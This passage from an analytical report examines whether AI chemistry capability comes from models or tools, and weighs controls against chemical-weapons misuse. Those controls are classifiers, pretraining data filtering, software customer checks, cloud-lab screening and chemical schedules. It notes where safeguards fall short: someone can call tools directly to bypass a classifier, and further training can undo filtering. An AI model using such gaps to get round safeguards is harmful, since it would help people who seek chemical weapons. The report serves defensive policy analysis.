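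Adding the separate gains from the tools and the model can also overestimate performance. On elastic tensors, adding DeepSeek's gain from the engineered package to Opus's lead over DeepSeek predicts a score of 0.84 for Opus with the package, but it scored 0.59. So none of the three views gives a forecast for chemistry as a whole, and a forecaster first has to identify the kind of task.

Progress in models and progress in tools are also becoming less independent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tool library that helped Kimi K2.5, and a coding agent wrote the naming program NISPO. If models write more of the tools, better models will speed up tool development, and older models will get some of the benefit by using those tools. A forecast based on how quickly chemists released software in the past would not account for this effect.

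### Why a test without tools gives a lower bound

A forecaster usually wants to know the best score that a capable user could get from a model. If t is the tool set and e is everything else about the set-up, such as the prompt and the reasoning budget, then

best attainable score = max over t and e of s(m, t, e) ≥ s(m, none, e)

A model's score without tools is a lower bound on what a user could achieve with it, because the user can always leave the tools out. This is true even for exam questions on which tools lower the score. A test with any one tool set also gives a lower bound, and a badly chosen set can give a weaker one than no tools at all. An evaluator who has both scores should use the higher, though the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

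This is a bound on the score in that test, not on success in the laboratory or on unpublished problems.

An early attempt to measure how loose such bounds are came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five kinds of improvement that developers can make after the initial training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating training data. To compare them, they asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that ten times the compute raises a score by 20 points, and a tool raises it by 14. The tool's compute-equivalent gain is then

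10^(14/20) ≈ 5

Most of the surveyed improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. Those that required fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The survey included no new experiments, and it is now three years old. Developers have since trained much of the benefit of step-by-step prompting into reasoning models, so the gain from prompting alone is probably smaller today. The measure also fits some chemical tools badly. No amount of training compute is equivalent to a spectrometer, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored zero on exact-match retrosynthesis without tools, so there is no trend in compute against which to compare a retrosynthesis tool.

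More recent work uses the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a test shows and what a model can do with better support. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers in five applied fields, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It credits the safety organisation Apollo Research with observing early on, in 2024, that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed when evaluators elicit their capabilities better. The audit adds that published research has its own gap, which publication delays and limited access to models may widen. For example, the evidence about tools and chemistry exam questions relies on 2024 models.

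### Why a fixed set of tools goes out of date

Keeping the tools the same makes scores comparable from year to year, but the scores gradually become less informative. Some tools stop working, as several of ChemCrow's had by the time Yu and colleagues built ChemToolAgent. Others limit the score. Even a much better model would still get 42% if it always passed on the answers from ChemToolAgent's retrosynthesis tool. A model can also learn to do a tool's job, and then the tool no longer provides the gain that the test was meant to measure.

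Updating a test makes its scores harder to compare over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that Anthropic added harder problems to its organic chemistry benchmark, restricted which software packages the model could install in most of its life-science tests, and removed outside network access from one test on laboratory protocols. It says the protocol scores differ slightly from those in an earlier card as a result. On a biology benchmark, any effect of the tighter restrictions was within the noise. Each change seems reasonable, but a forecaster who plots scores from successive cards on one line will mix changes in the test with changes in the model.

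### What good elicitation requires

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to fine-tune the model, optimise its prompts, try several agents at once and connect it to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". The effort is supposed to match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The assessors scored this 75%. They wanted the developer to specify what resources it assumed those people had and how much compute it would spend on fine-tuning.

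That standard is hard to meet in chemistry because small details of the set-up, such as worked examples in the prompt or the way a simulator returns its output, have changed scores so much. An evaluator therefore needs tools that fit the task, a scaffold that tolerates formatting errors, enough steps to finish, and a full reasoning budget. OpenAI says in its notes on the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. That removes one source of underestimation, but a user with better tools could still exceed the result, so it is a lower bound on capability.

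Refusals also lower scores. Anthropic found that its weapons-related tests were prone to refusals, and ran many of those tests on an earlier version of the model without the usual safety training. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

The user's skill also affects the results. In Anthropic's tests, a group of its science fellows needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Novices and specialists can therefore get different results from the same model and tools, so a report on a test should describe the participants as carefully as the software.

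### How developers test chemical capability

Anthropic's card describes two kinds of chemistry test, both with tools. In the first, specialists in chemical and biological defence tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model, generally with web search and research tools available. They rated its help from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could give). Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Because the raters were so few and disagreed so widely, their scores are weak evidence about the trend in chemistry. The card's automated tests of weapons risk are all biological.

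The second kind is an ordinary capability benchmark in organic chemistry. Its tasks include working out structures from spectra, planning syntheses, predicting products and reading images of structures. The models could run code and edit files.

| Model | Score with code tools (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 64.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 |
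| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2 |

All the models had the same kind of tools, so the 26-point range is evidence that the underlying model matters on these tasks. Anthropic gives no tool-free scores for them, so readers cannot calculate how much the tools add or whether that gain varies by model. It ran its protein design benchmarks only without tools. Each benchmark in the life-science part of the card has one condition, and Anthropic does not discuss what difference the tools make. Anthropic has since released a newer version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

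OpenAI rates biological and chemical risk together. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations for both risk levels, High and Critical, under biological capabilities. SecureBio's outside assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), is also about biology, and found mixed changes from earlier models but no distinct step up. A forecaster may therefore learn much more about biology than about chemistry from the joint rating.

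In 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 had stayed below that threshold, as BGR reported. ChatGPT agent had a web browser, a terminal for running code and connections to outside data, and at first glance these tools seem to explain why it crossed the threshold.

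But OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes the agent as a new model in the same family as o3, so both the model and the tools had changed. OpenAI also made the classification as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way. It then gave its next flagship, GPT-5, the same rating when running in its reasoning mode. We can't tell from this episode how much the model and the tools each contributed. Testing o3 with the agent's tools would have come much closer to separating their effects.

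OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what the model can do in cybersecurity "with the right tools and access". A similar statement about chemistry that named the tools would be more useful to a forecaster than the rating alone.

Developers can also raise chemical capability without a new generation of models or a new tool. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further, and tested it on medicinal chemistry among other subjects. OpenAI reports that it outperforms GPT-5.5 on useful biological skills, often with fewer tokens. Forecasters who track only major model releases would miss such gains.

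### How far open-weight models trail

If the model view is right, the lag between closed and open-weight models indicates when a chemical skill will become available to anyone with enough computing power. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on a general index of AI ability. For each open-weight model, he looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

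The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. A single figure for the lag therefore depends partly on the measurement date.

The research group Epoch AI provides another estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its estimate on the length of task that models can complete, and the forum post *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* give estimates for cybersecurity.

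| Estimate | Area | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, best US open-weight model (Amazon Ergo) | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | General | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | General | 8–10 months |
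| UK AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

None of these estimates is for chemistry. The closest is probably from the nonprofit SaferAI, which put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Many chemistry tests are public, and given the difference between public and private benchmarks, a lag measured on them would probably understate the real one.

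The chemistry results in earlier sections suggest that the lag varies widely by task. Kimi K2.6 slightly beat GPT-5.4 at identifying molecules from NMR spectra when both had the same tools, but DeepSeek-V3.2 solved fewer than half as many MolQuest structures as Gemini 3 Pro.

Tools make any such lag harder to use in forecasting. Suppose closed models gain 2 points a month on some test, and open-weight models are four months, or 8 points, behind. A free tool that adds 20 points to the best open-weight model would put it 12 points above the best closed model without tools, a score that closed models would take another six months to reach without tools. If the tool helps both models equally, the four-month lag between them remains. But a forecaster who added that lag to the tool-free trend for closed models would predict that an open-weight agent will reach this score in ten months, when it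 can already do so with the tool.

### A repeated two-by-two test

Most of the missing information could come from a small evaluation, repeated perhaps every six months. It needs two models and two conditions:

- The reference model never changes. It should be an open-weight model, because a company can withdraw a closed one. The newest model is whichever is strongest at the time.
- In one condition the models have no tools, which is the one tool set that cannot go out of date. In the other they have the best tools available at the time.

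The reference model without tools should score about the same in every round. If it does not, the questions or the grading have changed, and the other scores are not comparable between rounds. Scores for the newest model without tools show progress in models, and scores for the reference model with tools show progress in tools.

The table gives invented results, in percent, for a first round and four possible second rounds. The sum in the last column is the newest model's first-round score with tools (50) plus the two separate trends.

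| | Reference, no tools | Reference, with tools | Newest, no tools | Newest, with tools | Sum of trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 | |
| Better models | 20 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Better tools | 20 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 45 | 40 | 85 | 65 |
| Substitution | 20 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 95 |

The newest agent reaches 70 whether only the models or only the tools have improved, so testing that agent alone could not distinguish the two cases, which lead to different forecasts. If the models have improved, open-weight models should gain the new ability after the usual lag. If the tools have improved, people who downloaded the reference model long ago can already use them, and further gains depend on new tools.

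If the tools and the model multiply each other's effects, the agent scores 20 points more than the sum of the two trends. A forecaster should then expect further surprises and track the complete agent more closely than either part. If the tools and the model substitute for each other, the agent scores 25 points less than the sum. The newest model has probably learned to do some of what the tools do, or the score is approaching the limit of what the tools allow. In that case, adding the trends would overestimate future progress.

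The test needs more questions than many chemistry benchmarks have, because the interaction combines the errors of four scores. If each score is near 50% and the errors are independent, its standard error is

2 × √(0.25 / n) = 1 / √n

where n is the number of questions. With 200 questions that is about 7 percentage points, so an interaction of 10 points could easily be chance. With 1,000 it is about 3. Giving every agent the same questions usually reduces the error somewhat. The evaluator should also keep the questions private, and report tasks that need one tool call separately from those that need many, since the interaction may have opposite signs in the two groups. Adding the best open-weight model of each round as a third row would give an estimate of the lag in chemistry, with tools and without.

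## What does the answer imply for restricting chemical capability?

Restricting either models or tools works best when an agent needs both, because then neither can make up for the loss of the other. Restricting chemicals and equipment helps whether or not the agent needs both, because no software can replace a starting material. Governments and companies already use all of these controls, which vary a lot in how much they burden legitimate chemists.

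The two invented cases from the first section show why the interaction matters here. Restricting tools leaves a user with the strong model alone, while restricting the strong model leaves the user with the weak model and tools.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 90 | 80 |
| Tools restricted | 55 | 30 |
| Strong model restricted | 60 | 20 |
| Both restricted | 20 | 10 |

In Case B, where tools and the strong model multiply each other's effects, either restriction alone removes more than 60% of the performance. In Case A, where tools and the model partly substitute for each other, either restriction alone removes less than 40%, and both are needed to bring the score down to 20.

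Real tasks can be more lopsided. On forward synthesis prediction, Claude lost most of its score without ChemToolAgent's tools, while replacing Claude with GPT-4o lowered the score by only 2 points. Restricting the model would have achieved almost nothing there. The task is harmless, so these figures illustrate the reasoning and not the size of any danger.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that read conversations and block those in which they detect forbidden content. A classifier can screen an agent's work whether the chemistry comes from the model or the tools, because the request, the tool calls and the answer are all text it can read. But it can't stop people from using the tools directly, as someone could probably have done with ChemCrow's. To the extent that capability lies in the tools,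 a model's refusal mainly makes that capability less convenient to use.

It is harder to separate dangerous chemistry from the rest of chemistry. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes classifier instructions that follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty banning these weapons. The classifier flags hostile use, or practical guidance towards it, and allows industrial, academic, medical, environmental, regulatory, historical and defensive chemistry. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic applied classifiers to chemical weapons and had a language model pick out conversations about ordinary chemistry, such as what to do about acid on a lab coat. A developer can use a collection like that to measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless questions.

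Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when the danger is rare. Let r be the share of requests that are dangerous, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flags that are correct = r × c / [r × c + (1 − r) × f]

Suppose that 10 in every million chemistry requests are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Out of a million requests, it flags 9 or 10 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of its flags are correct. These figures are invented, but any check for a rare danger has this problem.

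An error rate of 0.5% would be a minor nuisance to most chemists, but the errors would probably mainly affect toxicologists, people who design chemical detectors and others whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden kind. A developer could reduce the burden on these users by checking who they are and then giving them accounts with fewer restrictions.

### Removing hazardous knowledge from training

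When a model refuses a request, the knowledge is still in its weights. Developers can also try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data. The most relevant test for chemistry is *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a small classifier to score every document for harmfulness, then trained pairs of models from scratch, with one model in each pair trained on the filtered data and the other on the unfiltered data.

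On multiple-choice questions about such weapons, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

None of the harmless tests showed a significant drop, including one on chemistry and biology. But filtering had a modest effect in absolute terms. After allowing for guessing, the unfiltered model got about 12% of the answers right and the filtered one about 8%. The model was medium-sized and had little knowledge of the subject even without filtering. The results are also reported as a single score for all four kinds of weapon, which doesn't show how well filtering works for chemistry.

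A stricter filter would remove more, but much of the loss would fall on chemists. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly damaged the model's ordinary chemistry and biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an attempt to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, in which the strict version of the filter also dropped the articles on chemistry, medicine and earth science. The paper's alternative is to steer the unwanted knowledge into one part of the network during training and then delete that part. This removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

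Filtering is more useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further and run it without the developer's classifiers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which filtering resisted tampering better than other methods and took orders of magnitude more computing to undo. In that work, the effect of filtering also grew with model size, up to 5 billion parameters. If the trend continues, filtering may affect a leading model more than the modest result at Anthropic suggests.

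In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also, at intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. Restoring the knowledge to a model with 1 billion parameters then took more than 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Most of this research uses biology or medicine, and results may differ for chemistry, where the dangerous facts are closely connected to what students learn in ordinary courses.

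Filtering training data takes little computing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it on biological threats, using a list of terms to pick out suspicious documents and a small classifier to check them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. Testing whether a filter works is expensive because it means training whole models from scratch, and the researcher Stella Biderman told Fortune that few academic or nonprofit groups can afford it. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

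Tools limit what any of these methods can achieve. Filtering removes facts from the weights but leaves the model able to read. Coscientist, for example, could use an unfamiliar laboratory language once it had the documentation. An agent with access to the literature could make up for some gaps in its training in the same way, so a developer who relies on filtering also has to control what the agent can look up. Filtering is therefore the model control that depends most on the view that capability is in the weights.

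*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could spare legitimate users by offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete model at a reasonable cost by training the filtered one on the missing material, rather than training a second model from scratch. Most chemists would probably never notice the difference, and those who did would have to apply for access. The arrangement works only for closed models, since a developer cannot take back a complete model after publishing its weights.

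### How long closed weights help

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can update its classifiers, keep records and close accounts. These controls become much less useful once a comparable open-weight model exists, which by current estimates takes less than a year.

The value of the delay depends on the task. If a tool does the hard part, an older open-weight model may already be good enough, and keeping the newest one closed changes little. If success takes a long series of good decisions, as in many of Crucible's research tasks, the leading models have an advantage, and a delay keeps that advantage under control for a while. Governments and developers can use the time to find out what the new models can do and to strengthen other controls. But the delay lasts only a few months, and changing an international control list takes much longer.

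Closed weights also create problems for chemists. Researchers may be unable to send confidential data to another company's servers, and a closed model can change or become unavailable in the middle of a project. Open weights avoid both problems, which is a good reason to look for safeguards, such as filtering, that still work after the weights are published.

### Checks in chemical software

ChemCrow is an early example of an agent with a built-in check. Its instructions require it to find out whether the molecule in a request is a known controlled chemical before it continues. When a user asked for a synthesis of paracetamol, ChemCrow went ahead and included advice on safe handling in its answer. When Bran and colleagues tried it with a controlled chemical, it stopped and warned that proposing compounds with similar properties would be illegal and unethical.

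The check doesn't hinder most chemists, and the safety advice is useful to them. But people with permission to work on controlled substances would have to manage without the agent. The check is also better at preventing accidents and casual misuse than at stopping someone determined, because ChemCrow's code is public and the check covers only chemicals known to be controlled.

Companies that sell synthesis-planning software can check the customer as well as the molecule. The main proposals come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention. A working group of its scientific advisers spent 2025 studying AI, and the result is the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group found that some vendors do little or nothing to verify their users. It lists three measures that vendors could take:

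- Confirm a user's identity, and where appropriate their employer and purpose, before giving access to advanced functions.
- Screen requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals.
- Test new models for dangerous abilities before release.

None of this is binding. The group states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thinks the organisation could contribute to certification standards. It recommends that the OPCW keep an up-to-date list of vendors, especially those that give the public access without checks, and warn them of the risks. It also wants a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, that national authorities could use to recognise misuse.

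The main argument against controlling software is that models can increasingly do without it. ether0 no longer needs the reaction predictor that helped train it, and a coding agent wrote the naming program NISPO. Customer checks also apply only to services that a company runs, and much chemical software is free to download. Restricting a commercial program may therefore achieve little if a good open-source alternative exists or a model can write one.

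That argument is strong for programs that encode published methods, but weaker for tools that contain unpublished data. Wang and Tyrin (2026), in *onepot-Bench 0*, tested language models partly on private laboratory results. The models predicted reaction outcomes worse than a simple baseline drawn from experimental data, and none did significantly better than chance at choosing between catalysts. Even a model that can write the code for a reaction predictor cannot supply measurements it has never seen, so access controls on such data should remain useful for longer.

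Language models also remove an accidental safeguard by making specialist software easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can take the first steps in using specialised biological software, and warn that this could lower the expertise a user needs. If the same is true in chemistry, vendors can no longer assume that only trained people will get results from their products.

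Identity checks are a small burden for chemists at universities or large companies, who can usually prove their employer and purpose. They are harder on independent researchers, new companies and scientists at institutions the vendor does not know. Checks on purpose are also difficult because a company may not want to tell a software vendor which molecule it is working on.

### Screening by cloud laboratories

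A better model cannot replace a cloud laboratory such as the one Coscientist used, so screening the customers of these laboratories makes sense whether an agent's skill in chemistry comes from the model or from software.

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a customer uses a cloud lab. The customer creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the provider's software and may send in samples. The laboratory runs the experiment and returns the data, and sometimes the products. The provider can check the customer at sign-up, the plan before the experiment runs, and the data and products it sends back. Brockmann and colleagues warn that screening may currently be too limited to deter a motivated person, and that many young companies know little about their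 obligations under export law.

The problem is manageable because there are still few providers. The OPCW group cites the research institute RAND, which counted 15 organisations. The group recommends that the OPCW monitor automated laboratories, work with their developers and run practical exercises to see what these laboratories make possible.

Legitimate customers already give most of the information that an identity check needs. Reviewing their experiments would be more intrusive because the plans can reveal a company's research. Manual review would also slow down a service that people buy partly for its speed. Providers could limit both problems by reviewing only the experiments that an automatic check flags.

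### Controls on materials

The Convention has 193 member states and sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules, roughly by how much legitimate use they have. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no legitimate use, while industry uses some Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (2021) explains that each schedule lists weapons agents in one part and their precursors, the chemicals used to make them, in another. Many countries copy the schedules into their export control lists.

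The Australia Group, an informal body of 43 participants including every EU member state, adds another layer of control. Its participants agree on common lists of precursors, equipment, software and technical information, and each requires a licence to export anything listed. These rules control physical goods better than knowledge, because they generally exempt basic research and information in the public domain. Those exemptions presumably cover most of what a language model learns from textbooks and published papers.

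Routine declarations and licences cover only listed substances, which is the usual objection to material controls, but the law is broader. The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Exporters may also need a licence for an unlisted item if they know, or the authorities have told them, that it may be meant for a weapons programme. These wider rules depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. Suppliers are well placed to notice, and the OPCW group's suggested warning signs include the purchase of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason.

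Control lists still do not cover all dangerous chemicals, and AI may widen this gap. The working group notes that chemists could in principle make thousands of relatives of known agents that current controls do not cover. It recommends that the OPCW use synthesis-planning and property-prediction software to find the gaps first. Language models may not yet help much to recognise unlisted dangers. Wang and Tyrin report that models that can distinguish established controlled substances from harmless compounds may still do poorly on unfamiliar relatives, which suggests that they have memorised the lists without learning what makes a compound hazardous.

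Material controls also need money and staff. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A government that expects AI to make dangerous knowledge more common has more reason to fund this work.

The burden on chemists is easier to predict with controls on chemicals than with controls on models. Companies that make, buy or export listed chemicals need licences and must keep records, and most have had decades to adapt. Other chemists are hardly affected. Adding a widely used chemical to a list would change that, so the lists cannot cover everything that might be dangerous.

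### Does hands-on skill matter more than either?

Some specialists think that the debate about models and tools misses the main obstacle, because planning a synthesis is the easiest part of making a chemical weapon. According to the OPCW group, the need for practical experience, precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains has historically limited the illicit production of highly toxic chemicals. Brockmann and colleagues similarly argue that cloud laboratories can help with development and testing but not with producing a weapon on a large scale.

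The best experimental evidence for this comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in 2025. The organisers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Only about 6% of the participants completed all three core tasks, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the group with language models had no statistically significant advantage. Blocked answers are unlikely to explain these results, because the models ran without safety classifiers.

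That result rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. About 6% of 153 people is only nine. If the groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference between their success rates was

√(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 / 76) ≈ 0.04

or 4 percentage points. A true increase from 4% to 8% would double the number of people who succeed, and the trial could easily have missed it. Active Site also saw signs of modest help on individual tasks, some of which participants finished earlier or in fewer attempts.

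The evidence on the other side is more varied. The UK AI Security Institute found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that people overrate unwritten laboratory skill as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that the need for such skill does not always stop people, but we cannot infer from one success how many others tried and failed.

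Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the trial, points out that the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo was not made up of novices. It argues that the greater concern is people with some training who lack a particular piece of knowledge or access to equipment, because they can use a model's advice. It proposes testing each expert on matched tasks with and without a model. The criticism seems fair, because many more of the people who would attempt such work in chemistry have partial training than have none, and a trial of novices cannot show how much a model helps those with partial training.

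A simple calculation shows what is right and wrong in the argument from hands-on skill. Suppose that a project succeeds only if three independent stages do:

P(success) = P(plan) × P(materials) × P(laboratory work)

Suppose the chance of success is 50% for planning, 10% for obtaining materials and 10% for the remaining stage, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%. A perfect plan raises this only to 1% because the other stages limit the total, but doubling the chance of obtaining materials would have the same effect. The absolute gain from better planning is small while the other barriers are high, and it grows as soon as one of them falls.

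Automation could lower the laboratory barrier. Brockmann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that customers of cloud laboratories still need experience to set sensible goals and foresee failures, and that working remotely makes mistakes harder to catch early. The OPCW group expects laboratories to rely less on such experience as they automate, and wants the OPCW to track that change in particular. If hands-on skill is the main barrier today, the case for new controls is strongest for services that could supply that skill.
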